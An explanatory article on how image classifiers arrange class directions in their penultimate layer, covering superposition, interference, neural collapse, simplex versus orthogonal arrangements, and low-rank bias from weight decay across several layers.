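# Superposition and orthogonal class directions in layers wider than the number of classes

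## What would it mean for each class to have its own direction?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". The picture passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations. The last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, feeds a final layer that computes one score per label. Researchers treat the activations of a layer with d units as a point in d-dimensional space, and much of their work is based on the idea that a network represents what it detects as directions in that space.

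A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Many classifiers have more units in the penultimate layer than classes, so each class could have its own direction, orthogonal to all the others, though training may not produce this arrangement. The alternative is for directions to overlap. The best-known form of overlap is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions.

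### From activations to class scores

Write h for the activations of the penultimate layer, a vector of d numbers (d is the layer's width), and K for the number of classes. The last weight matrix has K rows of d numbers each. Row wᵢ is the class vector of class i, and the network uses it to compute that class's score, the logit:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

The dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the results", and bᵢ is a constant the network learns for each class. The predicted label is the one with the largest logit. During training, another function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is high when the correct label has a low probability.

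*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) describes class vectors as the directions along which a network reads evidence for each class. They are convenient to study because, as the paper points out, anyone can copy them directly from the weights, without an estimation step that might introduce error.

The activations supply a second set of directions, the class means. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) ran the training images through a network and averaged h over the images of each class to get its class mean. They then subtracted the average over all images, because they cared about how the classes differ from one another. This subtraction changes the angles between the means. The definitions don't require a class vector, which belongs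 to the weights, to point the same way as the class mean. But Papyan and colleagues found that the two converge late in training, as part of a pattern they named neural collapse.

### Orthogonality and interference

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, meaning they are at a right angle. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

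Suppose a layer has two units and two classes, with the class vector (1, 0) for cat and the orthogonal vector (0, 1) for truck. A picture of a cat that produces the activations (3, 0) then gets a cat logit of 3 and a truck logit of 0. If the truck vector is instead at 60 degrees to the cat vector, at about (0.5, 0.87), the same activations give a truck logit of 1.5. This false signal is interference. If the angle is 120 degrees, the truck logit is −1.5. This is also interference, but it doesn't harm the classifier, because it widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong one from 3 to 4.5.

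For any number of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all of length one and present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the readout along direction j is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j.

The term aⱼ is the true signal, and the sum is interference, which vanishes if the directions are orthogonal or if nothing else is active.

Interference between class vectors gives an attacker more ways to change a network's prediction. Stevinson and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that flips the predicted label. For a small linear network with more classes than hidden units, they derived the most efficient change for turning class j into class k. This change alters the evidence for every class i in proportion to the overlap between wᵢ and the difference wₖ − wⱼ. When class vectors overlap, the attack can therefore also use the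 evidence for other classes, which it would leave unchanged if the vectors were orthogonal. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search closely matched the derived ones, with an average cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Stevinson and colleagues treat superposition as sufficient but not necessary for this kind of weakness, so orthogonal class vectors would not guarantee safety.

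### Features other than classes

A network that recognises beagles presumably detects ears and fur along the way. Such properties are called features, and a class is one kind of feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for properties of the input that a layer represents as directions. The layer's activations are then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

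The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions, prefer "properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own", and admit that this is slightly circular. The assumption that each feature has one direction also has known exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from language models that some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. These doubts apply to any count of the features in a layer, but not to a count of its classes.

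### The toy model of superposition

To find out when features share dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network on invented data. Its input is a list of N features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list x into d hidden units, fewer than N, by h = Wx, so column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i. The network then rebuilds the list using the same matrix:

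x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, giving more weight to errors on features the experimenters declare more important.

How a network with two hidden units represents five features depends on their sparsity, or how often they are zero. When the features are rarely zero, the network represents the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

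A version without the ReLU never does this. Its loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length, and the second grows with every overlap, whether positive or negative. This linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

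The ReLU removes some of the error caused by overlapping feature directions. Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1. The network's output for an absent feature j is then ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ). With no bias, this is zero whenever the angle between the two directions is at least 90°. Negative interference therefore causes no error, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Errors still occur when two features that share a dimension are active together, but sparsity makes this rare.

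Shi and colleagues work this out for the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. If one unit stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, a ReLU decoder recovers both correctly unless both are on. Then they cancel, and the decoder outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other gives an error of p, so sharing the unit is better when p is below one half. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without, and at p = 0.01 they are 0.0002 and 0.01. The exact threshold depends on the decoders, since outputting the dropped feature's average instead of 0 would reduce the error without sharing. Sharing needs the ReLU, because no linear decoder recovers more than half of the variance of either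 feature from the shared unit, however sparse the features are.

Three features in two dimensions behave similarly. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, a ReLU decoder can recover any one of them exactly when the other two are inactive. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so the layer has the same activations as when no feature is active, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

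A feature in the toy model therefore has three possible fates: a dimension of its own, a share of one, or no representation at all. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of a single extra feature and found that the switch from one outcome to another is abrupt. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) expresses the outcomes as a number, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives:

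Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², with the sum including j = i.

This capacity is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all the others, 1/2 for one in an opposite pair, and 2/5 for one at a corner of the pentagon. The capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most d.

### When there is room for everything

This budget suggests that when there are no more features than dimensions, each feature can have a capacity of 1 and no two have to overlap. Toy networks fit this intuition, at least when they are trained to reconstruct every feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders like the one above on 12 features whose correlations form a ring, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden units, the feature directions formed a circle that mirrored the correlations. With six to ten units, they formed pairs pointing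 in opposite directions. With 12 units, the weights converged to the identity matrix, which gives each feature its own orthogonal direction.

A classifier only has to make the right logit the largest, without rebuilding anything, and the cat and truck example showed that a negative overlap can help with that. Classes are also unusual features. In a dataset with one label per image they never occur together, and if they are equally common, each appears in only one image in K. Elhage and colleagues simulated sets of features in which only one can be active at a time, and found that their network placed such features in opposite directions when it was short of dimensions. It kept features that occur together orthogonal where it could. They suggest fur, ears and eyes as one such group in an image classifier, and corners, windows and doors as another. By the toy model's logic, then, classes should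 be among the features that can overlap with the least harm. But this does not predict what happens in layers with more dimensions than classes, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes from their toy models to real networks.

### Why the test concerns directions and not neurons

Researchers often find neurons (the units of a layer) that respond to several unrelated features, and call them polysemantic. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so looking at single neurons is not an easy way to check the intuition about overlap.

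Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Two features lie along the axes of a two-unit layer, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. The dot product of the directions is still zero (−0.5 + 0.5), and rotating back restores the original directions exactly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, notes that in any layer with as many neurons as features, the neurons are polysemantic if the feature directions do not align with them. The toy model applies no activation function to its hidden units, so rotating them and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. An activation function such as ReLU on the hidden layer breaks this symmetry and favours features that align with neurons, though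 it does not guarantee alignment.

For this reason Prieto and colleagues define superposition in terms of directions. A set of features is in superposition if every feature in it has a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and if a single decoder can recover all of them to within a chosen error. The rotated pair fails the first condition. A set of overlapping features that no decoder could separate would fail the second. Shi and colleagues observe that a set of fewer than d features can meet both conditions, so overlap alone does not show that a layer holds more features than dimensions. As Elhage and colleagues and Stevinson and colleagues use the term, superposition also requires more features than dimensions.

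Overlap does not always indicate superposition, because directions can also overlap by accident, even in layers with ample neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes how two unrelated features may happen to be most strongly tied to the same neuron at the random start of training, and how training then strengthens both ties. With N features and d neurons, any given pair starts out this way with probability 1/d. In about half of these cases, the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, so a ReLU at the output can distinguish them and training does not separate them. This gives roughly N²/4d shared neurons, or about four for 256 features in a layer of 4,096. The estimate assumes a penalty that favours sparse activations and training data that show one feature at a time. Independent features that often appeared together would create pressure to separate them, but classes in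 a single-label dataset never appear together. Unlike in the rotation, the two directions here do overlap (their cosine is −1), although the layer is sixteen times as wide as it needs to be.

### Class overlap and feature overlap

A claim that a classifier "uses superposition" can therefore mean two things, which need separate evidence. In class overlap, the K class directions are not orthogonal to one another. In feature overlap, the layer also represents other features, such as fur, wheels or types of background. These features and the classes together outnumber the layer's d dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal.

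Superposition and overlap between class directions can each occur without the other. Ten orthogonal class directions in a layer of 384 units leave 374 dimensions, where training might fit 50 other features or several thousand, and several thousand would require superposition. The class vectors for two dog breeds might also overlap heavily in a layer that has fewer features than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues expect this overlap when similar classes share part of their representation, and it need not be a defect. If fur is evidence for both breeds, some of the apparent interference between them is shared evidence that belongs in both logits.

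Class overlap can also be measured more reliably than feature overlap. Measuring it requires the last weight matrix, or a pass over labelled images, and some dot products. To measure feature overlap, researchers must first propose what the features are and estimate their directions, and a mistake in either step can create apparent overlap or hide real overlap.

### Which networks have the width

Class overlap is the only kind of overlap for which we can tell in advance whether the layer has enough dimensions to avoid it, because the number of classes, K, is known. The layer has enough if its width, d, is at least K, which is true of some common networks but not others.

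| Network and task | Width d | Classes K | d / K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer on CIFAR-10 | 384 | 10 | 38 |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 512 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, predicting the next token | 4,096 | over 128,000 | 0.03 |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of labelled photographs, and the first four networks are standard image classifiers. The vision transformer is the one Stevinson and colleagues trained. In some experiments they inserted a narrower layer before the class scores to force an overlap, and the width of 384 applies to the version without that layer. Llama 3 8B is a language model, so each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a class. Jiang, Qu and Zhu (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, list language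 models, retrieval systems and face recognition as the areas where classes far outnumber dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues cite ResNet-18 and Llama in support of the view that superposition is the norm in widely deployed architectures. For classes, their argument does not apply to ResNet-50, which is from the same family as ResNet-18 but has room for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 1,048 dimensions left over. Even when a layer has fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions need not overlap much. Shi and colleagues quote the Welch bound, a classical result that when N directions lie in d dimensions and N is larger than d, some pair must have a cosine of at least √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))) in absolute value. For the 1,000 class vectors of ResNet-18, this minimum is about 0.03, an angle within two degrees of a right angle. A shortage of dimensions does not explain any larger overlap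 between its classes.

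## How much width do the classes need?

Two dimensions are enough for a classifier to rank the right class first, however many classes there are. More dimensions allow a larger margin, which is the gap between the right class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. With K classes, the largest possible margin requires K − 1 dimensions, one fewer than K orthogonal directions need. Standard training tends to move the class vectors towards the arrangement with the largest margin, even in layers with hundreds of extra dimensions.

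### Margins in three arrangements

To compare arrangements on equal terms, suppose that every class vector has length one, the constants bᵢ are zero, and an image of class i produces activations equal to wᵢ. Class i then has a logit of 1, and every other class has a logit equal to the cosine between its class vector and wᵢ. The margin is 1 minus the largest of these cosines.

An orthogonal frame consists of K vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Every incorrect class has a logit of 0, so the margin is 1.

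In a simplex arrangement, K unit vectors spread out evenly, like lines from the centre of a triangle or tetrahedron to its corners. Every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which gives a margin of K/(K − 1). The vectors sum to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the others, and together they fit in K − 1 dimensions. No arrangement of unit vectors can give every class a larger margin. The squared length of the sum of any K unit vectors equals K plus the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs, and it can't be negative. The average cosine is therefore at least −1/(K − 1), and so is the largest.

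The third arrangement spaces the K vectors equally around a circle, so it uses only two dimensions. Neighbours are 360/K degrees apart, and the margin is 1 − cos(2π/K).

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Margin, K = 10 | Margin, K = 100 | Margin, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | K − 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| Orthogonal frame | K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The margin on the circle is always positive, so exact activations always get the right label. But real activations vary from image to image. With 1,000 classes on a circle, an activation vector that is off by more than 0.18 degrees gets the wrong label, whereas in an orthogonal frame it can turn up to 45 degrees towards another class's direction before it is mislabelled.

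A network can also enlarge its margins by making its vectors longer, because logits scale with the product of the two lengths. That product would have to be about 50,000 to give a margin of 1 with 1,000 classes on a circle. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, discourages such long vectors. Extra dimensions allow the same margin with much shorter vectors.

### Neural collapse

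Papyan, Han and Donoho's 2020 study is the main evidence on which arrangement trained networks approach. They trained three families of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. They trained 480 networks because they tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination of classifier and dataset, then kept the rate with the lowest final test error. All the networks used weight decay and the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss stays above zero even when the network labels every training image correctly, so training can keep changing the network after that point. They counted this late phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

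They found four patterns that strengthened as training continued, and gave each a measure that falls to zero when the pattern is perfect:

- The examples of a class converge to their class mean. The measure is tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where Σ_W is the covariance of activations around their own class means and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, so the formula amounts to dividing the spread within classes by the spread between them.
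- The centred class means form a simplex. This has three measures: the variation in their lengths, the variation in their pairwise cosines, and the average distance of those cosines from −1/(K − 1).
- The class vectors line up with the centred class means. The measure is the squared difference between the two matrices after rescaling both to the same overall size.
- The predicted label becomes the label of the nearest class mean. The measure is the share of test images on which the two rules disagree.

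Papyan and colleagues applied the simplex measures to the class vectors as well as the class means, and both approached the same simplex arrangement. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a ResNet trained on it typically has 512 units in its penultimate layer, so a perfect simplex would use nine of the 512 dimensions.

Apart from the last measure, these results concern training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to test images, and describes several settings in which stronger collapse in training went with worse test performance. In the original study, the median gain in test accuracy during the late phase was 0.35 percentage points, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet. Neural collapse is good evidence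 about the geometry that long training approaches, but much weaker evidence that this geometry improves performance on new images.

### Why the optimum is a simplex or an orthogonal frame

Most theoretical explanations rely on a simplified model that Mixon, Parshall and Pi set out in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). This unconstrained features model drops all the layers before the penultimate one. It treats the activations of every training image as free variables and optimises them directly, together with the last weight matrix. A version with penalties minimises

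average loss + (λ_W/2)|W|² + (λ_H/2)|H|² + (λ_b/2)|b|²

where W holds the class vectors, H holds the activations of all training images, b holds the constants, and |·|² is the sum of squared entries. The three λ values set the strength of the penalties. The penalty on H stands in for weight decay on the missing layers, which limits how large the activations can become.

The model assumes that a large network can produce almost any activations for its training images. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* by giving the CIFAR-10 images random labels. Wide enough networks still fitted the labels, and their activations still collapsed, even though the images in each class had nothing in common except their label. Zhu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with the penalty on its activations instead of the usual penalty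 on all its weights. The collapse was similar, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.9%, compared with 78.4% with the usual penalty.

For cross-entropy with K or more dimensions and equally common classes, they proved that every optimum of the model is a simplex, with each activation vector aligned to its class vector. One way to see why is to subtract the average class vector from every class vector, which changes each logit by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so they stay the same, but the weights get smaller. Class vectors that don't sum to zero are therefore always larger than they need to be for the probabilities they give. Among those that do sum to zero, an even arrangement is best, because under cross-entropy, moving one wrong class's vector closer to the correct one adds more loss than moving another away by the same amount removes. Even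 spacing and a zero sum give a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two class vectors.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that, when d is larger than K, the model has no local minima other than these optima, so training should not get stuck in a different arrangement. The optimisers SGD, Adam and L-BFGS all led to collapse in a ResNet-18, although the resulting networks differed noticeably in test accuracy.

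Squared error can lead to a different result. Training pushes the logit of the right class towards 1 and all the others towards 0. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, proved that without the constants b, the optimum is an orthogonal frame. This is because a rival's logit is then 0 only if its class vector is at a right angle to the activations. If b is learned without a penalty, every constant is 1/K at the optimum. The dot products must then be 1 − 1/K for the right class and −1/K for each rival. The ratio of the second to the first is −1/(K − 1), and the optimum is again a simplex.

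The penalties shrink both solutions without changing their angles. With n examples per class, the dot products are 1 − c times their targets, where c = K√(nλ_Hλ_W). When c exceeds 1, all class vectors and activations are zero at the optimum, because the penalties outweigh the benefit of fitting the labels. For an intermediate penalty on b, the optimum may be neither a frame nor a simplex, though Tirer and Bruna observed that the centred activations still formed a simplex.

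Neither arrangement follows from the width alone. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes in its survey of this theory that the result depends on the constraints or penalties, the model of the features and, when some classes are more common than others, the class frequencies. Without penalties, squared error in this model has infinitely many optima, many of which show no collapse.

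Critics have objected that the model ignores both the data and how hard it is for earlier layers to produce the activations. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) partly answer this objection in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They proved that when these networks are trained end to end with weight decay, their optima approach those of an unconstrained features model as the number of blocks grows. If each block has two linear layers, the proof requires the weight decay to tend to zero. It also covers only the best solutions, which training may not find. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that in other deep models, weight decay across layers can favour solutions with fewer directions, so a simplex is no longer optimal.

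### How centring turns one arrangement into the other

Subtracting the average of an orthogonal frame's vectors from each vector turns the frame into a simplex. In the earlier example with two classes, the cat vector was (1, 0) and the truck vector was (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. Their cosine is −1, the simplex value for K = 2.

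Centring K orthogonal unit vectors, by subtracting their mean from each, changes every pairwise dot product from 0 to −1/K and every squared length from 1 to 1 − 1/K. Dividing the new dot product by the new squared length gives a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between each pair. The centred vectors sum to zero, so they span K − 1 dimensions instead of K.

The second pattern in neural collapse is limited evidence about overlap, because Papyan and colleagues centred the class means before measuring their angles, and orthogonal class means would also form a simplex once centred. In many networks, the penultimate activations come straight from a ReLU and are never negative. Two uncentred class means in such a network can't have a negative cosine, so a simplex can only appear after centring. The class vectors are better evidence, since they can contain negative numbers and Papyan and colleagues didn't centre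 them. The cosines between them also approached −1/(K − 1), as the theory for cross-entropy predicts.

### Does a simplex count as superposition?

A simplex resembles a small case of superposition because it places K vectors in K − 1 dimensions, with no two at right angles. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, regard neural collapse as distinct from superposition despite "certain qualitative similarities". They state this view only briefly, but the two models they describe involve different tasks. In their model of superposition, several features out of a large set are active at once, and a decoder has to identify them. In neural collapse, each image has exactly one label, and training adjusts the class vectors and activations so that the network outputs that label.

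Their paper also gives some support to the opposite view. Its introductory example of superposition represents red, green and blue as three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, which is a simplex with K = 3. Its theorems show how many on/off features a ReLU decoder can always identify when they are active together. If no two vectors have a positive cosine, this number is the largest k for which the sizes of any k − 1 overlaps with a given vector add up to less than 1. Each overlap in a simplex has size 1/(K − 1), so k is K − 1. The decoder can identify every combination except the full set, whose vectors cancel out. A simplex can therefore store many features at once, although a classifier with one label per image never uses this ability.

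In a layer with K or more dimensions, the overlap makes no difference to the classifier's predictions. A simplex of unit-length class vectors can be made orthogonal by adding the same vector u to each, where u is orthogonal to all of them and has squared length 1/(K − 1). This raises every pairwise dot product from −1/(K − 1) to 0. Every logit changes by the same amount, u · h, so the probabilities stay the same. Only the weight penalty differs, because each squared length grows from 1 to K/(K − 1). The negative cosines therefore arise because they slightly reduce the weight penalty, not because the layer has too few dimensions.

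A simplex in a layer of K or more units therefore counts as superposition under Prieto and colleagues' definition. It doesn't under Elhage and colleagues' definition, because the classes don't outnumber the dimensions. For judging whether classes have their own directions, a simplex is practically equivalent to an orthogonal frame. The angle between two class vectors in a simplex is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for 1,000, and the interference is always negative. Clearly positive cosines between class vectors would be a better sign that classes share directions.

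### Fixing the last layer in advance

If training always leads to the same arrangement, there may be no need to learn it. In one of two experiments testing this, Zhu and colleagues fixed the last weight matrix as a simplex and trained the rest of the network, apart from the constants b. They used a ResNet-18 on MNIST, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy matched that of networks with a learned last layer, and the ResNet-50 reached about 95%. The researchers calculated that for ImageNet, fixing the last layer would remove 8% of the trainable parameters of a ResNet-50 and 53% of those of ShuffleNet, a much smaller network in which the last layer makes up a larger share.

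In the other experiment they trained all the weights but reduced the penultimate layer to exactly K units. Accuracy was again about as high as in the wider networks, and neural collapse still occurred. The change removed 20.7% of the parameters from the ResNet-18 trained on MNIST and 4.5% from the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Ten units were therefore enough for ten classes on these two fairly easy datasets.

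Other researchers have fixed the last layer on harder problems. *Fix your classifier* (2018), which predates the work on neural collapse, used a fixed orthogonal matrix. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is nearly the same as a simplex when there are many classes. *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (2022) reports a gain of 1.6 percentage points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from adding a fixed matrix that separates the classes as far as possible. The earlier layers can evidently adapt to evenly spaced class vectors chosen in advance. These experiments don't show which arrangement a network would learn by itself. *Fix your classifier* also suggests that a fixed orthogonal matrix may suit closely related classes badly, as one possible reason for its difficulties with a language model, where the classes are words.

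### When classes outnumber dimensions

A layer of d units can hold a simplex of at most d + 1 classes. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens just beyond this limit, when K is between d + 2 and 2d. They studied the unconstrained features model with cross-entropy, but fixed all class vectors and activations at length one and left out the constants b.

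In d dimensions, at most d + 1 vectors can all be more than 90 degrees apart. With d + 2 to 2d vectors, the closest pair can be at most 90 degrees apart. Taking d orthogonal directions and their opposites gives 2d vectors that reach this limit. They point to the corners of an orthoplex, which is a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. The largest cosine between any two of them is 0, so the margin is 1, the same as for 2d mutually orthogonal vectors, which would need 2d dimensions.

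For 1,000 classes, the best possible margin is therefore 1.001 in a layer with at least 999 units, exactly 1 with 500 to 998 units, and below 1 with fewer than 500. With 512 units, ResNet-18 can keep all 1,000 ImageNet class vectors at least 90 degrees apart, but most of them would have to form opposite pairs, like those in the toy model of superposition.

When K is less than 2d, several arrangements share this best margin. Each consists of groups of vectors, with every group at right angles to the others. For example, six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron and one opposite pair. Alcala and colleagues proved that the choice among these arrangements depends on the temperature, a number by which the network divides its logits before turning them into probabilities. A sufficiently high temperature favours groups of nearly equal size, such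 as the two triangles, while a sufficiently low one favours a single large simplex with opposite pairs.

With fewer than K/2 dimensions, some pairs of class vectors must have positive cosines, but separation decreases gradually as the width shrinks. Jiang and colleagues derived bounds implying that the width needed for a given separation grows roughly with the logarithm of K, so a million classes need about twice the width of a thousand. They also trained a ResNet-18 with ten penultimate units on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and its class vectors approached the best possible separation when the temperature was low.

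Experiments on accuracy are consistent with this. *Maximally Compact and Separated Features with Regular Polytope Networks* (2023) argues that fixed orthogonal classifiers lose accuracy when classes outnumber dimensions, because the class vectors can no longer all be orthogonal. Yet *Fix your classifier* reports the same final ImageNet accuracy for fixed and learned last layers in networks with 512 and even 256 units. In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* (2025), Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov compressed the activations of trained networks with a random matrix and trained a new last layer on the compressed activations. A vision transformer for 100 ImageNet classes scored 94.0% with its original 768 dimensions and 93.3% with 64. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 fell further, from 82.4% to 80.2%, although its 128 remaining dimensions still outnumbered the classes. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov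 used one random seed, and both networks had been trained at full width. The results show that a trained network's solution can fit into few dimensions, but not that a narrow network would have found it.

With too few dimensions, the classes also can't all be equally far apart, so it matters which ones are neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two units in its penultimate layer on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement is a square, in which each class has two neighbours at 90 degrees and one class opposite. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up as neighbours. When the researchers fixed the class vectors so that cats and dogs were opposite each other, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that kept them as neighbours.

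## Why can using fewer directions than classes be cheaper?

A simplex gives the lowest total of training loss and weight decay penalty when a single weight matrix follows freely chosen activations. Some networks instead end in several fully connected layers, with weight decay applied to each. These networks can reach a lower total by representing K classes in far fewer than K − 1 directions, even if every layer has at least K units. Researchers call this tendency low-rank bias, because the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses.

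### How the penalty adds up over several layers

To study this bias, researchers extend the unconstrained features model. They still optimise the activations H of one layer directly, but they place L weight matrices after it and penalise all L + 1 matrices. With L = 1, this is the original model. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, mainly studied a version without activation functions between the layers. The logits of all training examples then form the matrix

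Z = W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ H

with one column per example. Many different sets of matrices multiply to the same Z, and weight decay favours the set with the smallest total squared size.

The simplest case is a chain of L + 1 single numbers that must multiply to s. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so each number is s^(1/(L+1)) and its square is s^(2/(L+1)). If the product is 16, each square is 16 with two numbers (4 × 4) but 4 with four numbers (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If the product is 1, each square is 1, however long the chain is.

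Matrices follow the same rule. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. Garrod and Keating showed that wherever training can come to rest, all L + 1 matrices have the same singular values and their directions line up from one layer to the next. Each direction in Z therefore has its own chain of equal numbers. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of Z, the smallest penalty that can produce it is

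(λ/2) (L + 1) Σ sᵢ^(2/(L+1))

where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

With L = 1 the exponent is 1, so doubling the strength of a direction doubles its penalty. As L grows, the exponent approaches 0. Any positive number raised to a power near 0 is close to 1, so the sum approaches the number of directions in use. In a deep stack of layers, a few strong directions therefore have a smaller total penalty than many weak ones.

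*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the same effect by comparing the sizes of the products that weights of a fixed size can produce. Suppose the squared entries of each matrix add up to 1, and each matrix spreads this total evenly over r directions. Each direction then has strength 1/√r in each matrix, and the product of all L + 1 matrices has overall size r^(−L/2). A product that uses five directions is 2.4 times as large as one that uses nine when L = 3, and 19 times as large when L = 10. A larger product gives larger logits, and so larger gaps between the right class and the others.

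### A worked comparison for ten classes

Take ten classes with one training example each, and require the right logit to exceed every other logit by at least 1. Four arrangements can meet this requirement:

- In a simplex, every rival trails by exactly 1. Z has nine singular values equal to 1, so the sum in the formula is 9 at every depth.
- In an orthogonal frame, every rival also trails by exactly 1, but there are ten singular values equal to 1. The sum is 10 at every depth.
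- Five opposite pairs use one direction per pair, with one class at each end. The right class has a logit of 1, its partner has −1, and the other eight classes have 0. Z has five singular values equal to 2, so the sum is 5 × 2^(2/(L+1)).
- A circle uses two directions. Neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart, so the right logit has to reach 5.24 before its neighbours trail by 1. Z has two singular values of about 26.2, and the sum is 2 × 26.2^(2/(L+1)).

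| Arrangement | Directions | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 5 | L = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal frame | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Simplex | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Opposite pairs | 5 | 10 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Circle | 2 | 52 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2 |

These values are a worked example calculated from the formula, not published results. They can be compared within a column but not between columns, because they leave out the factor L + 1 in the full penalty.

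With L = 1 the simplex is cheapest, as neural collapse theory predicts. Adding one weight matrix makes the pairs cheaper than the simplex, and from L = 5 onward the circle is cheapest.

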